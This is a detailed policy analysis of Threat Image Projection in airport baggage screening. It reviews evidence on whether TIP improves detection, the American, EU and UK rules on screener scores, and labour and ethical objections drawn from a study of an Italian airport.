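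TIP may benefit from giving most of its feedback after images that contain a threat. In the meta-analysis, feedback after every image increased the criterion shift by 0.97 standard deviations, probably because nearly every message confirmed that a bag was harmless. TIP displays no message when a screener passes an ordinary bag. It does display one after an alarm on a bag without a test image, which may lead screeners to believe that their suspicions are usually wrong.

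### Scattered tests in the laboratory

Becker and colleagues ran the closest laboratory equivalent of TIP. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one block, half the students received 50 extra displays scattered among the others, each containing a T and followed by feedback. The rest received their 50 extra displays in a single burst, with a T in half of them. Both methods raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays about equally, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

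In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When every extra display contained the same letter, detection of that letter improved the most, but detection of the other letter did not improve. This suggests that test images of guns and familiar bombs might not help airport screeners detect a weapon that looks quite different.

The third experiment used an eye tracker to find out why. The 32 participants detected 68.0% of targets without the extra displays and 75.6% with them. Most of the gain came from looking at more of the targets, as the share they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. With the extra displays, participants looked first at objects that resembled the letter they had seen most often in those displays, but they did not inspect significantly more objects before giving up.

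Becker and colleagues suggest that the students became better at telling targets from other letters, because hits rose without a measurable rise in false alarms. The false alarm rates are weak evidence for this. If the students started with a false alarm rate of 1% and the two evidence curves were equally wide, a change of criterion alone could have produced the rise in hits while raising false alarms to only about 1.8%. An experiment of this size could miss that difference. The eye movements are better evidence because they show that the extra displays changed where the students looked.

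In the fourth experiment, with 81 students, detection of the letter that appeared in most of the extra displays improved with or without feedback. The feedback group had a higher overall hit rate (75.1% against 68.0%), which Becker and colleagues attribute partly to motivation. But this advantage did not differ reliably between the block with extra displays and the block without them, where nobody received feedback, so some of it may reflect a difference between the groups.

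Tests were also much more frequent in these experiments than at an airport. In the first experiment, one display in six was a scattered test, compared with about one bag in 34 at the European airport. However, test images at airports show many kinds of weapon, and the 2007 burst helped people find guns and knives that it had not included. Becker and colleagues leave open whether a varied set of weapons could make people more alert to weapons in general.

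### Evidence from airports

Fobes and McAnulty planned a trial that could show whether TIP improves detection. Certified screeners at Los Angeles International Airport would take a bomb detection test. One group would then work with TIP and a control group without it, and both would take two more tests. The trial focused on bombs because screeners already found most guns and other weapons, which left little room for improvement. Cormier and Fobes planned a before-and-after trial with no control group, so any improvement could have come from ordinary experience on the job. They also warned that they might not be able to separate the effects of learning from those of motivation.

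Other American evaluations examined instead whether TIP scores reflect skill. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) described two of them in a letter about allegations by Bogdan Dzakovic, a former member of the FAA's covert testing team. In a study at Reno, Nevada, in 1998 and 1999, the FAA compared how well the five screeners with the best TIP scores and the five with the worst detected physical test objects. Dzakovic said that one of the low scorers had done exceptionally well with the objects and that an FAA official had ordered her results removed. The investigators found no evidence of this, but they criticised the study because its TIP scores came from records that the screening company had collected well beforehand.

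According to the same letter, an FAA evaluation in 2000 showed that TIP was useful as an additional measure of detection ability. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image Projection*, Monichetti and Snyder (2000) also set out to compare screeners' performance on real and fictional threats. Even if performance on both matched perfectly, that would not show that working with TIP makes anyone a better screener.

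The most direct field evidence comes from Catchpole and colleagues, whose findings Becker and colleagues summarise. Detection rates rose at airports that adopted TIP compared with airports that did not, and screeners said the system made the work more engaging. This is encouraging, but airports that adopt a new system early may also have better managers, newer machines or more training. Unless airports were randomly assigned to receive TIP, the comparison cannot rule out these explanations.

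*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting catch trials, the medical equivalent of test images, did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Double screening is a demanding comparison because two people examine each image, so a single reader could still do better with catch trials than without them.

There is therefore little controlled field evidence that TIP improves detection. One likely reason is that a good trial needs a measure other than TIP itself, such as role-player tests, and these are scarce. Suppose screeners without TIP would pass 74% of role-player tests and screeners with it 79%. A trial would need about 1,100 tests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The European airport collected 1,184 usable tests in four years, so at that pace the trial would take more than seven years.

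Even if a trial found that TIP improved search, the cause would be uncertain, because TIP combines more frequent threats, practice, feedback and monitoring. Monitoring alone may have an effect. In a 2015 experiment by Y. Miyazaki, which Becker and colleagues cite, filming people during a search improved their overall detection but did not reduce the prevalence effect.

### When the message says there was no test

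When a screener flags a bag and then sees a message that it was not a test, the screener should become more suspicious of the bag, because the software did not insert what the screener saw. But experience may teach screeners to take the message as a sign that the bag contains no threat. A screener who takes 345 tests every half-year and catches 90% of them will find about 2,500 inserted threats in four years, many of them bombs, and probably no real bomb.

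The main protection is the required follow-up, in which staff are supposed to check the bag whatever the screener now believes. But the screener may describe the suspicion half-heartedly, or a colleague may search the bag less carefully because everyone expects a false alarm. A similar risk follows a correct response to a test image, because the screener must inspect the bag again just after learning that the bomb was fake.

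These risks are plausible, but the argument for them is based on how the procedure works, not on counts of missed threats. Airports could measure the first with role-player tests. Staff would need to record separately whether the screener stopped the bag and whether the search found the item. If searches often missed items after a correct alarm, the airport could compare alarms with and without a "no test" message, for instance by switching the message off at some checkpoints.

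### Looking for the inserted pictures

Screeners may also learn to search for test images instead of threats. Early versions of TIP made this easy. According to the Inspector General's letter, some versions inserted images at fixed intervals, so screeners could work out when the next one was due. Others displayed a threat when there was no bag in the machine. A screener who concentrated only when a test was due could get an excellent score while giving little attention to the bags in between. Later systems vary the spacing, which removes the timing clue.

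Clues within the image are harder to remove. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that artifacts could weaken security as well as distort measurement if screeners look for them instead of searching the bag. The eye movements in the laboratory study make this more plausible, since people's attention shifted towards things that looked like the frequent targets. If test bombs often lie at odd angles, screeners might start looking for odd angles. However, artifacts had only a small effect on the average score at the airport where researchers measured it, so most screeners probably don't find most test images this way.

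Screeners might also stop paying attention to trays of loose items if those trays never contained a test image, and a real gun under a jacket could get through. Riz à Porta and colleagues would therefore keep some tests in trays, although the inserted threats look less realistic there.

### What a score says about search without tests

A TIP score is most informative about a checkpoint where TIP is running. If screeners cannot tell test images from real threats until the message appears, they must search every bag as if it might contain either, so any extra alertness from TIP should help them find real threats too. This argument is weaker for new kinds of weapon than for threats that resemble those in the library.

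The score probably overstates how well screeners would detect threats at a checkpoint without TIP. They would see almost no threats, instead of a few, and would lose the practice and feedback that the tests provide. Nobody knows how much detection would drop. The gain of about eight percentage points in the eye-tracking experiment is a poor guide, because the participants were students looking for letters and saw far more tests than screeners do. The ranking of screeners might also change if some rely on the tests to stay alert and others search carefully anyway.

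TIP cannot measure how well screeners search when there are no test images, but an airport could compare their performance at different test rates. Each screener could work for several weeks with tests on 1% of bags and several weeks with tests on 4%, in random order and with images of equal difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 88% and 90%, the airport would need roughly 3,800 test events at each rate, or somewhat more to allow for differences between screeners. An airport with 700 screeners could collect that many within a few weeks. If hit rates were lower at 1%, they would probably be lower still with no tests. The airport would also need to compare how often screeners stopped ordinary bags at each rate, because a higher hit rate at 4% could mean only that screeners had become more willing to stop any bag.

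## What is done with a screener's scores?

In the United States and the United Kingdom, screeners with low TIP scores usually get more training. They can also lose the right to work at the X-ray machine, but that normally depends on separate examinations. Some details are secret, including the score American screeners must reach.

### The American rules

The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the government to carry out "operational testing" of airport screeners. Under section 44935(f), a screener who fails a test of some function may not perform that function again until they complete remedial training. The ban covers only that function, so someone who misses a gun at the X-ray machine could still do pat-downs while waiting for the training.

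The section doesn't define an operational test or mention TIP. GAO's 2016 report used the term for role-player tests. The TSA's own policy governs TIP scores, and the agency can change that policy without asking Congress. The TSA's security director at each airport has to check the results every month and assign remedial training to any screener whose hit rate is below a target. GAO's description of the policy doesn't mention barring these screeners from X-ray work until they finish the training.

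Giving every missed test image the legal effect of a failed role-player test would be impractical. At the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners took an average of 345 tests each in half a year. A screener who caught 90% of them would miss about 35 and have to leave the machine each time, which is more than once a week.

The law also requires an annual evaluation. To keep the job, a screener must still meet the qualifications, have a satisfactory record of performance and attention to duty, and show the necessary knowledge and skills. The TSA's evaluation, the Annual Proficiency Review, includes an X-ray image test at a computer and practical tasks such as pat-downs and bag searches. Screeners perform the practical tasks in a realistic setting, such as an unused lane.

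Until 2015, the TSA also sent observers to covertly check how screeners presented themselves, dealt with passengers and followed procedures. The table compares the consequences of these tests as GAO described them.

| Test | Result that matters | Consequence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Role-player test** | One failure | No work on that function until retrained | Federal law |
| **TIP** | Monthly hit rate below the target | Remedial training | TSA policy |
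| **Annual review** | Failing a part two or, in some cases, three times | Possible removal from the job | Federal law and TSA policy |
| **Covert check of conduct** | A failure | Decided by the local director | No specific TSA rule |

The strictest immediate consequence, a course before the next shift, is based on the smallest sample, a single role-player test. One such test is weak evidence of a screener's general ability, and even an average screener fails some of them. The rule is easier to defend as a response to a particular mistake. A screener who has just let a simulated bomb through may have misunderstood a procedure, and a short course is a small burden if they were just unlucky.

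The monthly TIP target is based on more evidence, but probably not enough. If American screeners are tested as often as those at the European airport, each takes about 58 tests a month. Based on that airport's figures, a score from that many tests would have a reliability of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, well below the 0.8 that Buser and colleagues recommend for compulsory retraining. The target is also a hit rate, so a screener can meet it by stopping more bags.

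According to GAO, screeners are removed from the job based on their annual test results, not their TIP results. The legal phrase "satisfactory record of performance" seems broad enough to include TIP results, but a test away from the screening line is a better basis for such a serious decision because examiners can control which images screeners see.

Even the results of these examinations depend on who marks them and how they are run. The share of screeners who passed at the first attempt fell in 2010, when TSA employees took over the evaluations from an outside contractor. According to TSA officials, the new evaluators scored less flexibly. The pass rate rose by a similar amount in 2015, after the TSA divided the review into quarterly parts and allowed up to two practice runs before a scored attempt at the practical tasks. Neither change in the pass rate is good evidence that screeners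 had become worse or better at their work.

Poor results can also lead to training for everyone. After the 2015 undercover tests of body scanners, the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered further training for all screeners and supervisors. By the end of that September, about 98% of the workforce had completed an eight-hour class on home-made bombs, pat-downs, the tricks people use to manipulate staff, and the limits of the checkpoint equipment. Training everyone was reasonable because the tests could not show which individuals were at fault, though it took time from people who may not have needed the class.

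### Missing results

A monthly target is useful only if somebody collects the scores, and GAO found that the national TIP results were incomplete in every fiscal year from 2009 to 2014. In 2013, the worst year, nearly 14% of airports reported no data, or roughly 60 of the almost 440 that TSA regulates. By 2014, all airports in the two highest of the five risk categories were reporting at least some data, but the gaps in the two lowest categories, which include the smallest airports, had generally grown.

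Other airports may have sent only part of their results. The TSA could not easily tell how much was missing because the number and type of machines in use at each airport kept changing. GAO concluded that the data were too unreliable to describe national trends.

Some airports had no scores to send because software problems kept TIP off for long periods on the new X-ray machines they had received between 2009 and 2012. Screeners on those machines had no test images to practise on and no scores that could show a need for training.

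At other airports, the tests were running but the older machines could not upload the results automatically. Staff had to download them from each machine and enter them in the national database, and some did not. This was less harmful because the local director could still see the scores. Officials at all ten airports that GAO contacted said their directors monitored TIP results and used them to decide who needed training. A few airports had no flights for part of the year or had lost them entirely, but the TSA acknowledged that this did not explain all the gaps.

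TSA headquarters had no procedure for checking whether every airport had reported. It had planned to install automatic uploading on all new machines but paused the plan after hackers broke into the systems of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

The missing data affected the image library because headquarters used the results to replace images that nearly everyone caught and to check whether images that many missed were unrealistically hard. GAO was also concerned that headquarters could not be sure low-scoring screeners were getting the required training. GAO had raised a similar problem in 2005, when the TSA could not document that screeners had received the remedial training required by law. TSA policy at the time also did not say who was responsible for ensuring that they received it. The TSA had since addressed both problems.

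### What the TSA changed

In October 2016, the TSA issued a directive and a handbook with new procedures for running TIP and submitting results. According to GAO's follow-up, headquarters also sent its regional offices monthly reports that identified airports with missing data. The October 2016 report for one region listed four airports. By May 2017, staff had obtained the data from three of them, and the fourth had too few passengers to produce any. GAO closed its recommendation. This example shows that the new procedure worked in one region, but it is weak evidence of how complete the national data have been since.

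GAO had also recommended that the TSA analyse the national results for trends that could improve training. After looking at several months of data, the TSA reported in July 2017 that TIP was good for keeping screeners vigilant but could not help to design training, because the software inserts threats into passengers' bags at random. The agency said it would rely instead on intelligence about current threats, role-player tests and training sessions in reading X-ray images. GAO accepted this and closed the recommendation.

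The TSA's reason is not convincing. Random insertion makes a single result hard to interpret, but much of the randomness averages out over many results. Riz à Porta and colleagues had enough data from one airport to identify items that screeners often miss, and a national system would have far more. The TSA also chose to rely on role-player tests when its local teams' results were still less reliable than they should have been.

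In 2018, Congress similarly amended section 44935 to require recurring training, including training on emerging threats in response to weaknesses that role-player tests had revealed. The amendment does not mention TIP.

### The European Union

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) contains the EU's published rules on TIP. In the version in force in January 2020, every screener had to use a unique identifier, and the system had to be able to store individual results for at least 12 months and produce reports from them. One person had to be responsible for the system's settings, and only authorised people could change them. National authorities had to check regularly that the settings were correct, the projections were realistic and the library was up to date.

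These provisions set no minimum hit rate or test rate. They require only that airports be able to set the percentage of test images, and refer to a separate decision, C(2015) 8005, for further requirements. The European Commission explains in the regulation's preamble that measures containing sensitive security information belong in a decision that it sends to the member states but does not publish. The public therefore cannot know whether the EU has a common pass mark.

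In the United States, the existence of a target is public but the number is not. A sensible argument for secrecy is that a published target would give attackers a rough idea of how often screeners miss threats. But keeping it secret also prevents outsiders from calculating how many competent screeners fall below the target by chance.

The EU's rules on recertification changed on 1 January 2026. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025), people who operate X-ray machines have to pass three parts:

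- a theory test or an interview with a panel
- a standardised test with X-ray images of varying difficulty, covering every relevant category of prohibited item
- either a practical test or an evaluation of their performance at work, as the national authority defines it

A screener who does not complete recertification within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, loses the security entitlements that come with certification. The employer could still give that person other work.

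TIP results would be an obvious source for an evaluation of performance at work, although the regulation does not mention TIP here. They could not be the only source, because the evaluation has to cover all of a person's duties, and test images do not measure how someone searches a bag by hand.

The evaluation at work is also the only part that the national authority does not have to conduct itself or delegate. If the authority hires a training institute for the other parts, that institute must be independent of airports, security companies and the instructors who train screeners, although certified instructors may carry out practical tests under the authority's supervision. An employer could therefore evaluate its own staff, partly from TIP scores, even though employers are mostly kept out of the rest of the process. This may be practical, since the employer has the records, but it makes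 the accuracy of those records more important.

The 2025 regulation also states that recurrent image training and testing should preferably be spread evenly over each six-month period. TIP does this almost automatically for anyone who works regular shifts at the machine.

### The United Kingdom

When the United Kingdom left the EU, it kept the 2015 regulation as domestic law and has since amended it. The UK version requires X-ray operators to recertify at least every three years through both a standardised image test and an evaluation of their performance at work. Unlike in the EU, a practical test cannot replace the evaluation. According to the government's legislation website, the text published there does not yet include all amendments.

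Screeners also have an individual evaluation every six months. They must receive the results, and their employer must record them and use them to find weaknesses and plan further training. The results may also count towards recertification. The rules do not require the evaluation to use TIP, but where it does, a six-month record is a much more reliable basis than the single month used in the United States.

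If a system stores TIP results for only the required 12 months, it will have deleted two thirds of the record by the time a screener is due for recertification after three years. The half-yearly evaluations would then be the main evidence of how the screener's performance had changed.

TIP can also count as a screener's recurrent training, but only if the library has at least 6,000 images of at least 1,500 different threat objects and the screener spends at least a third of their working hours on the equipment. Someone who rotates evenly between four checkpoint positions spends only a quarter of their time at the X-ray machine and would not qualify. The libraries at the European airport, with about 1,000 images each, would also have been much too small.

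A library of the required size nearly removes the problem of screeners remembering test images. A screener who took 690 tests a year would need almost nine years to see all 6,000 images once.

Screeners who do not meet the conditions need at least six hours of classroom or computer training every six months. This training may give them more practice with threats than TIP does, because 345 test images would take less than an hour in total if each took ten seconds, including the message.

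The classroom training can use either a standard library of at least 1,000 images or a mix of images of recently captured threats and the test images that screeners most often miss. The second option uses TIP results to choose training material. The TSA concluded in 2017 that it could not usefully do this.

In Britain, QinetiQ manages the threat images for cabin tests and sends the government a monthly analysis of the results. An airport's results are therefore much less likely to be missing for a year without anyone noticing.

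Section 44935 and the published European and British provisions on TIP and recertification do not link a screener's pay to test scores. An employer that wanted to pay bonuses for high scores would have to rely on its own policies or contracts. A bonus based on the hit rate alone would be unwise, because screeners could raise their hit rate by stopping more bags, including harmless ones.

### New machines and remote screening

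In the United States, replacing X-ray machines interrupted TIP for years. New screening systems also contributed to the fall in tests per screener at the European airport. An airport that replaces its machines gradually may have good records for screeners on the old machines but very few results for those on the new ones. Comparing the two groups would be unfair until the new system had produced enough tests.

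The new machines also change what a score means. The EU regulation requires equipment that detects explosives automatically to raise an alarm when it finds explosive material, when an object prevents it from checking, or when a bag is too dense to analyse. At the highest of the 2020 text's three standards for cabin baggage, the equipment must be able to screen bags that still contain laptops and liquids. Screeners then see fuller bags, which makes inserted threats harder to find, while fewer passengers break the rules by leaving something in their bag.

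If a machine detects explosives automatically, an inserted bomb can appear with or without an alarm. The test shows whether the screener wrongly overrules the machine when there is an alarm, and whether the screener finds a bomb the machine has missed when there isn't, which is probably much harder. An airport that combined the two in one hit rate could raise its average just by adding alarms to more of the test images. It would be better to report them separately, along with a third rate for guns and knives, which screeners have to find without the machine's help if it detects only explosives.

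Computed tomography (CT) scanners produce a three-dimensional image that the screener can turn. An inserted object therefore has to look right from every side, and screeners are less likely to miss it because of an awkward angle. A pass mark based on results from machines with a single flat view needs to be recalculated for CT, even if the screeners and the threats stay the same.

European rules normally allow screeners to view images for up to 20 minutes continuously, after which they must take at least ten minutes away from the images. At a checkpoint, they can move to another position, such as searching bags. CASRA points out that this rotation is harder to organise in a remote screening room, which is why airports have become interested in longer sessions. Screeners who spend more of their shift at the screen also take more tests, so their scores become reliable sooner.

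The greater benefit for measurement is that screeners in these rooms cannot see the passengers' bags, so an airport could test them with images of whole bags. By including some harmless bags, it could measure each cabin screener's false alarm rate. The airport would need a large library of images to meet the EU's 12-month requirement on repeated images. That requirement did not apply until September 2020 to automatic explosive detection machines used only for checked baggage, so earlier hit rates on those machines may depend more on screeners remembering the images.

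The EU amended its aviation security rules again in early 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) is meant to strengthen access control, vehicle examination, aircraft security, supplies and explosive detection dogs. For screeners in the EU, the more important change remains the new recertification process, which requires each national authority to decide how much a screener's record of performance at work should count.

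## What are the ethical and labour objections, and how strong are they?

In autumn 2013, a private security company at a medium-sized airport in northern Italy began to punish screeners for low TIP scores. The company sent a formal letter to anyone who caught fewer than 80% of the test images in a month, and cut their pay or made them work extra unpaid hours. The three screeners with the highest scores each won a €50 fuel voucher.

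*Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2017) describes what followed, based on 13 months of observation at the airport and later interviews with 24 of its more than 100 screeners. At about the same time, the X-ray equipment supplier replaced the image library. The old images mostly showed weapons and bomb parts, while the new ones also showed nail files, bottles over 100 ml, and small bottles that passengers may carry but must take out of their bags. The two companies made these changes independently, and Bassetti argues that together they angered screeners more than either would have alone.

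The screeners held meetings, some of them through their union, and took the matter to the Work Inspectorate, Italy's labour authority. The company eventually dropped the penalties. After that, a low score led only to a letter and two extra hours of computer training. Bassetti describes one airport, largely from the screeners' point of view, but few other accounts show in such detail how people work with TIP.

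### Deception and consent

Each test image may lead a screener to believe for a few seconds that a passenger is carrying a bomb. The employer does this on purpose, and the screener can't refuse without giving up the work, so a signed consent form is weak evidence that the screener freely agreed.

The usual reply is that staff are told they will be tested and scored, but not which image will be the next test. The TSA said on its website that it routinely tests officers with TIP and evaluates them individually. Warning staff before each test would defeat its purpose, because the score would only show how well they search just after a warning.

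Telling screeners that TIP is in use removes most of the deception, since they then expect many of the threats they see to be fake. The remaining deception is brief. At the Italian airport, screeners had 15 seconds to respond before a message revealed the test.

Many screeners seem to accept covert testing in principle. The screeners Bassetti studied generally approved of TIP's purpose, and detecting test images gave them some satisfaction. Everett Kelley (2026), president of the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), which represents TSA screeners, told Congress that screeners "are tested constantly through covert assessments" and presented this as a sign of their professionalism. Kelley was defending the federal workforce and had a reason to present the tests favourably, but a union that found them degrading would probably have chosen a different example.

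The objection is stronger when the notice is incomplete. If an employer tells screeners that the tests are for training and later cuts their pay because of the scores, it has misled them about something far more important than a single image. Screeners need to know what the scores are for, and a new use should apply only to tests taken after the employer announces it.

A union can also give or withhold consent more freely than one employee can. Whether US airport screeners can consent this way has been in dispute since March 2025, when the TSA (2025) announced an end to their collective bargaining. According to AVweb's *Officials Look to Void Labor Contract for 47,000 TSA Officers*, the agency later planned a new labour framework for January 2026, and the union AFGE promised to challenge it in court.

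### Punishment for bad luck and bad images

The Italian penalties were based on one month of results. If the screeners took about 58 tests a month, as they did at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, a screener with a true hit rate of 85% would fall below the 80% mark in about 15% of months. Over a year, that screener would have an 86% chance of at least one penalty.

The bonus had a similar flaw. Screeners rightly complained that the monthly percentage did not account for how long each person had spent at the machine. A screener with a true hit rate of 90% has a 35% chance of a perfect score on 10 tests, but only a 0.2% chance on 58. The vouchers would therefore have tended to go to people who had done little screening that month.

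Screeners also contested particular images. One screener missed a "Swiss card", a flat pocket tool that the screener and a colleague said was not prohibited, and photographed the monitor to dispute the letter that would follow. Artificial-looking images are a weaker ground for complaint, because the flaws that Riz à Porta and colleagues measured either made no difference or made the threat slightly easier to find.

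In the employer's defence, passengers and fellow screeners have a strong interest in not relying on someone who misses a third of all bombs. When the TSA announced the end of collective bargaining, it said that over 60% of respondents in an employee survey thought the agency let poor performers stay. That is a good reason to address poor performance, but an opinion survey can't show which people perform badly or whether test scores would identify them.

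AFGE's complaints are more about how the TSA disciplines people than about the tests. John Gage, then the union's president, called discipline at the agency "harsh and unfair" in Senate testimony (*The Rights of Transportation Security Administration Personnel*, 2007). Gage said managers punished minor problems severely but let their friends off lightly. The testimony gives no figures for this and does not mention TIP. His list of issues that screeners wanted to bargain over included overtime, shift rotation, safety equipment and parking, but not testing.

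Appeals matter more directly to screeners who dispute a score, because someone other than the manager who issued the penalty needs to check any score that affects their pay or job. In separate testimony, Kelley said that more than 41,000 screeners could not appeal adverse personnel decisions to an objective outside body. Kelley (2025) also warned that cancelling the 2024 labour contract would leave screeners without established procedures for shifts, leave and performance evaluations.

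The objection is very strong against fines based on a month of tests, but much weaker against two hours of extra practice, which is a small burden on a competent screener and may even be useful.

### Privacy and later uses of the data

A screener at the Italian airport told Bassetti that "we're controlled for everything". TIP adds a permanent record of each screener's mistakes that grows with every shift at the machine, a kind of record few office workers have.

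However, TIP is fairly narrow in what it observes. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, treat monitoring of thoughts, feelings or physiology as the most invasive kind, followed by tracking of body or location, with measurement of task performance the least invasive. A TIP score belongs in the last group because it measures how well screeners do a task they are paid to do, and one that affects other people's safety.

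The main privacy risk is that the records can show more than how well a screener detects threats. The logins that link each score to a person also show when that person was at the machine, and the times of their decisions can show how fast they worked. A manager could use these data to check on breaks or to pressure slow screeners, who may simply be careful.

The scores did gain other uses at the Italian airport. Bassetti reports that European rules required further training for screeners with low scores, but the results also affected the requalification test that screeners took every three years and, for a time, their pay.

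The law sets some limits. In Germany, works councils elected by employees have a legal say in whether and how an employer introduces technical systems that monitor performance. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids employers to reuse personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one, but a purpose as broad as "quality control" could cover many uses. An airport would do better to list the permitted uses of TIP data and who may see named results, and to exclude everything else. Research on workload or image difficulty can continue under such a rule, because it doesn't need names.

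### Stress and morale

Most evidence on whether monitoring harms workers comes from research on electronic performance monitoring. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) defines this as using technology to observe, record and analyse information about people's work. Most of the research took place in call centres and laboratories, so it is only an indirect guide to airport screening.

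The table compares the 2020 version of their meta-analysis (73 samples, 17,512 people) with Siegel, König and Lazar's 2022 meta-analysis (70 samples), *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*. Each figure is a correlation with monitoring, followed by its 95% confidence interval. The two teams searched much of the same literature, so their results are not independent.

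| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues (2020) | Siegel and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| **Stress** | .19 (.15 to .23) | .11 (.05 to .17) |
| **Job satisfaction** | −.02 (−.12 to .08) | −.10 (−.16 to −.04) |
| **Overall performance** | .05 (−.01 to .12) | −.01 (−.06 to .03) |
| **Feeling that privacy was invaded** | .34 (.04 to .64) | Not studied |
| **Counterproductive behaviour** | Not given | .09 (.02 to .16) |

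Monitored workers are, on average, somewhat more stressed than unmonitored ones. If monitoring and stress correlate at .11, and half of a workforce is monitored, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time. With a correlation of .19, the figure would be about 61%. The differences are small, but Siegel and colleagues point out that many people are monitored for hours a day over many years.

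The performance results weaken the common defence that monitoring at least makes people work better. Ravid and colleagues found a correlation of .11 between monitoring and performance of the main task, but Siegel and colleagues found no overall gain. Frequent assessment may still help in some jobs. *The Invisible Eye*, which reports two field studies, found that shorter gaps between assessments were associated with better call quality. TIP also has a training benefit, unlike counting a call-centre worker's calls.

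#### Which features make monitoring worse?

TIP combines monitoring with instant feedback and, at many airports, a target score. Both feedback and targets look harmful in the meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues. The correlation between monitoring and stress was .27 in studies with feedback and −.02 in studies without it. The correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −.31 with feedback and −.10 without it, and −.25 with performance targets and −.08 without them.

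There is good reason to doubt that feedback itself caused the difference in stress, because all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from real workplaces. An employee may have much more to fear from a bad score than someone who sorts pegs for a few minutes in an experiment. The estimate for satisfaction with targets is also uncertain, since it rests on two samples with 120 people in total.

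The purpose of the monitoring may matter too. In the 2020 meta-analysis, monitoring to appraise people or prevent losses was correlated with worse work attitudes (−.20). Monitoring to help people develop was correlated with better attitudes (+.20), but that estimate came from only three samples, and its confidence interval ran from −.26 to .61. Neither meta-analysis had enough studies to determine whether monitoring for training is less stressful. Ravid and colleagues found better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

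Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, a research summary, reports that monitoring harms job satisfaction more when employers use it to punish people, and that continuous or unpredictable monitoring is also associated with worse attitudes. An airport can stop using TIP to punish screeners, but it can't make the tests predictable without spoiling them.

#### Stress at the checkpoint

The screeners in Bassetti's study had many other sources of stress. One spoke of "360-degree stress" from angry passengers and from managers. Although TIP tested them at the X-ray monitor, nearly all of them preferred it to the other positions, mainly because they rarely had to deal with passengers there, but also because they could sit down. This suggests that most of them found the tests less unpleasant than the rest of the job.

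The penalties damaged trust. Some screeners saw them as a way for the company to prepare dismissals during an economic crisis. They also began to show colleagues their warning letters, and one of them had received a third letter in a single month. A low score no longer embarrassed them, because they did not believe it reflected their skill. Feedback loses much of its value once staff stop taking the scores seriously.

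### Effort in the wrong place

Bassetti's most troubling finding is that screeners began pressing the TIP button for nearly every bag or tray, except trays with shoes or a laptop. They scored a hit if the image was a test; otherwise, they learned from a message that it wasn't and could keep examining the bag knowing that what they saw was real. Each press stopped the belt, so queues grew.

Under the old system, screeners and managers saw frequent presses without a test as a sign of insecurity and inexperience. After the change, the practice became normal, and the local manager tacitly approved of it.

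Screeners can easily inflate their hit rates by pressing the button at random. Suppose a screener recognises 70% of test images and also presses the button for a random third of the remaining bags. The extra presses catch a third of the tests the screener would have missed. This raises the score to 80%, just enough to avoid a penalty, without improving the screener's ability to recognise a bomb.

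The screeners had a reasonable explanation for pressing the button for everything. With everyday objects in the library, they had to consider whether a packet of sweets might be a test. "But then you forget the knife!" one of them said. Pressing the button every time spared them that question, and they considered it safer.

Screeners also learned to recognise specific test images. When an unfamiliar one appeared, they showed it to colleagues nearby and talked about it. One screener caught an image of three round objects, and a colleague remembered missing "the three balls" before. Neither knew what the objects were, so remembering the image would hardly help them find a similar device.

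Screeners sometimes warned each other when they noticed a test image on a neighbour's monitor. An airport would want them to do this with a real bomb, but during a test the warning credits one person's detection to another. Bassetti found that the warnings continued even though a voucher for the top three screeners might have discouraged them by making colleagues compete.

Other jobs have similar problems. Siegel and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Stanton and Julian in which employees concentrated on the monitored parts of their work and neglected the rest. Their meta-analysis found slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing, among monitored employees. This correlation does not show that monitoring is the cause, since employers may monitor people more closely where misconduct is already common.

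An airport can respond by removing harmless objects from the library and checking how often each screener presses the button when there is no test. Ending the penalties is not enough, since the pressing continued at the Italian airport after the company dropped them. Scores still counted towards requalification, and the library still contained ordinary objects. This is one of the most serious objections to TIP, because shifting screeners' attention from threats to scores harms passengers as well as screeners.

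### Blame

When a screener misses a test image, the system records the screener's name but not that a colleague was off sick, that the queue reached the entrance, or that a supervisor had just told everyone to hurry. Managers who look at a ranking of individuals may therefore retrain the people at the bottom and leave working conditions unchanged.

The pressure can come from several levels above the screener. According to one screener in Bassetti's study, the airport's management demanded that queues be avoided, and the security company and shift supervisors passed that demand down to the screeners. Even the national aviation authority's inspectors tested for speed. During one visit, they asked screeners to check four complex bags in less than 30 seconds and to stop the belt only for a bomb. One screener stopped it to look more closely at a tangle of cables, and an inspector told her she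 shouldn't have.

Gage made a similar argument about the United States in 2007 testimony, describing chronic understaffing, long hours, split shifts, and the replacement of experienced screeners by newcomers with a few weeks of training. The testimony put the rate of injury and illness among TSA employees at close to 30% in fiscal year 2006, compared with a federal average of 5%. Gage was campaigning for bargaining rights, and the figures are nearly twenty years old, but problems on that scale would affect detection in ways that no individual screener could correct.

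Against this, the field studies of workload and remote screening found larger differences between screeners than between ordinary working conditions. But those studies compared conditions within an airport. If an airport is short of staff all year, everyone's hit rate may be lower, and comparing its screeners would not reveal it.

TIP data can also help workers argue for better conditions. For instance, Meuter and Lacherez found that detection fell in long, busy sessions, which is a good argument for breaks and adequate staffing. An airport that uses its records only to rank people ignores this evidence. The objection is therefore strong against individual rankings used alone, but weaker against TIP itself.

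### Safeguards

The most important safeguard is to require a minimum number of tests before a screener's score has any serious consequence. Scores at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied took an average of 214 tests, or just under four months of normal work, to reach the recommended reliability of 0.8.

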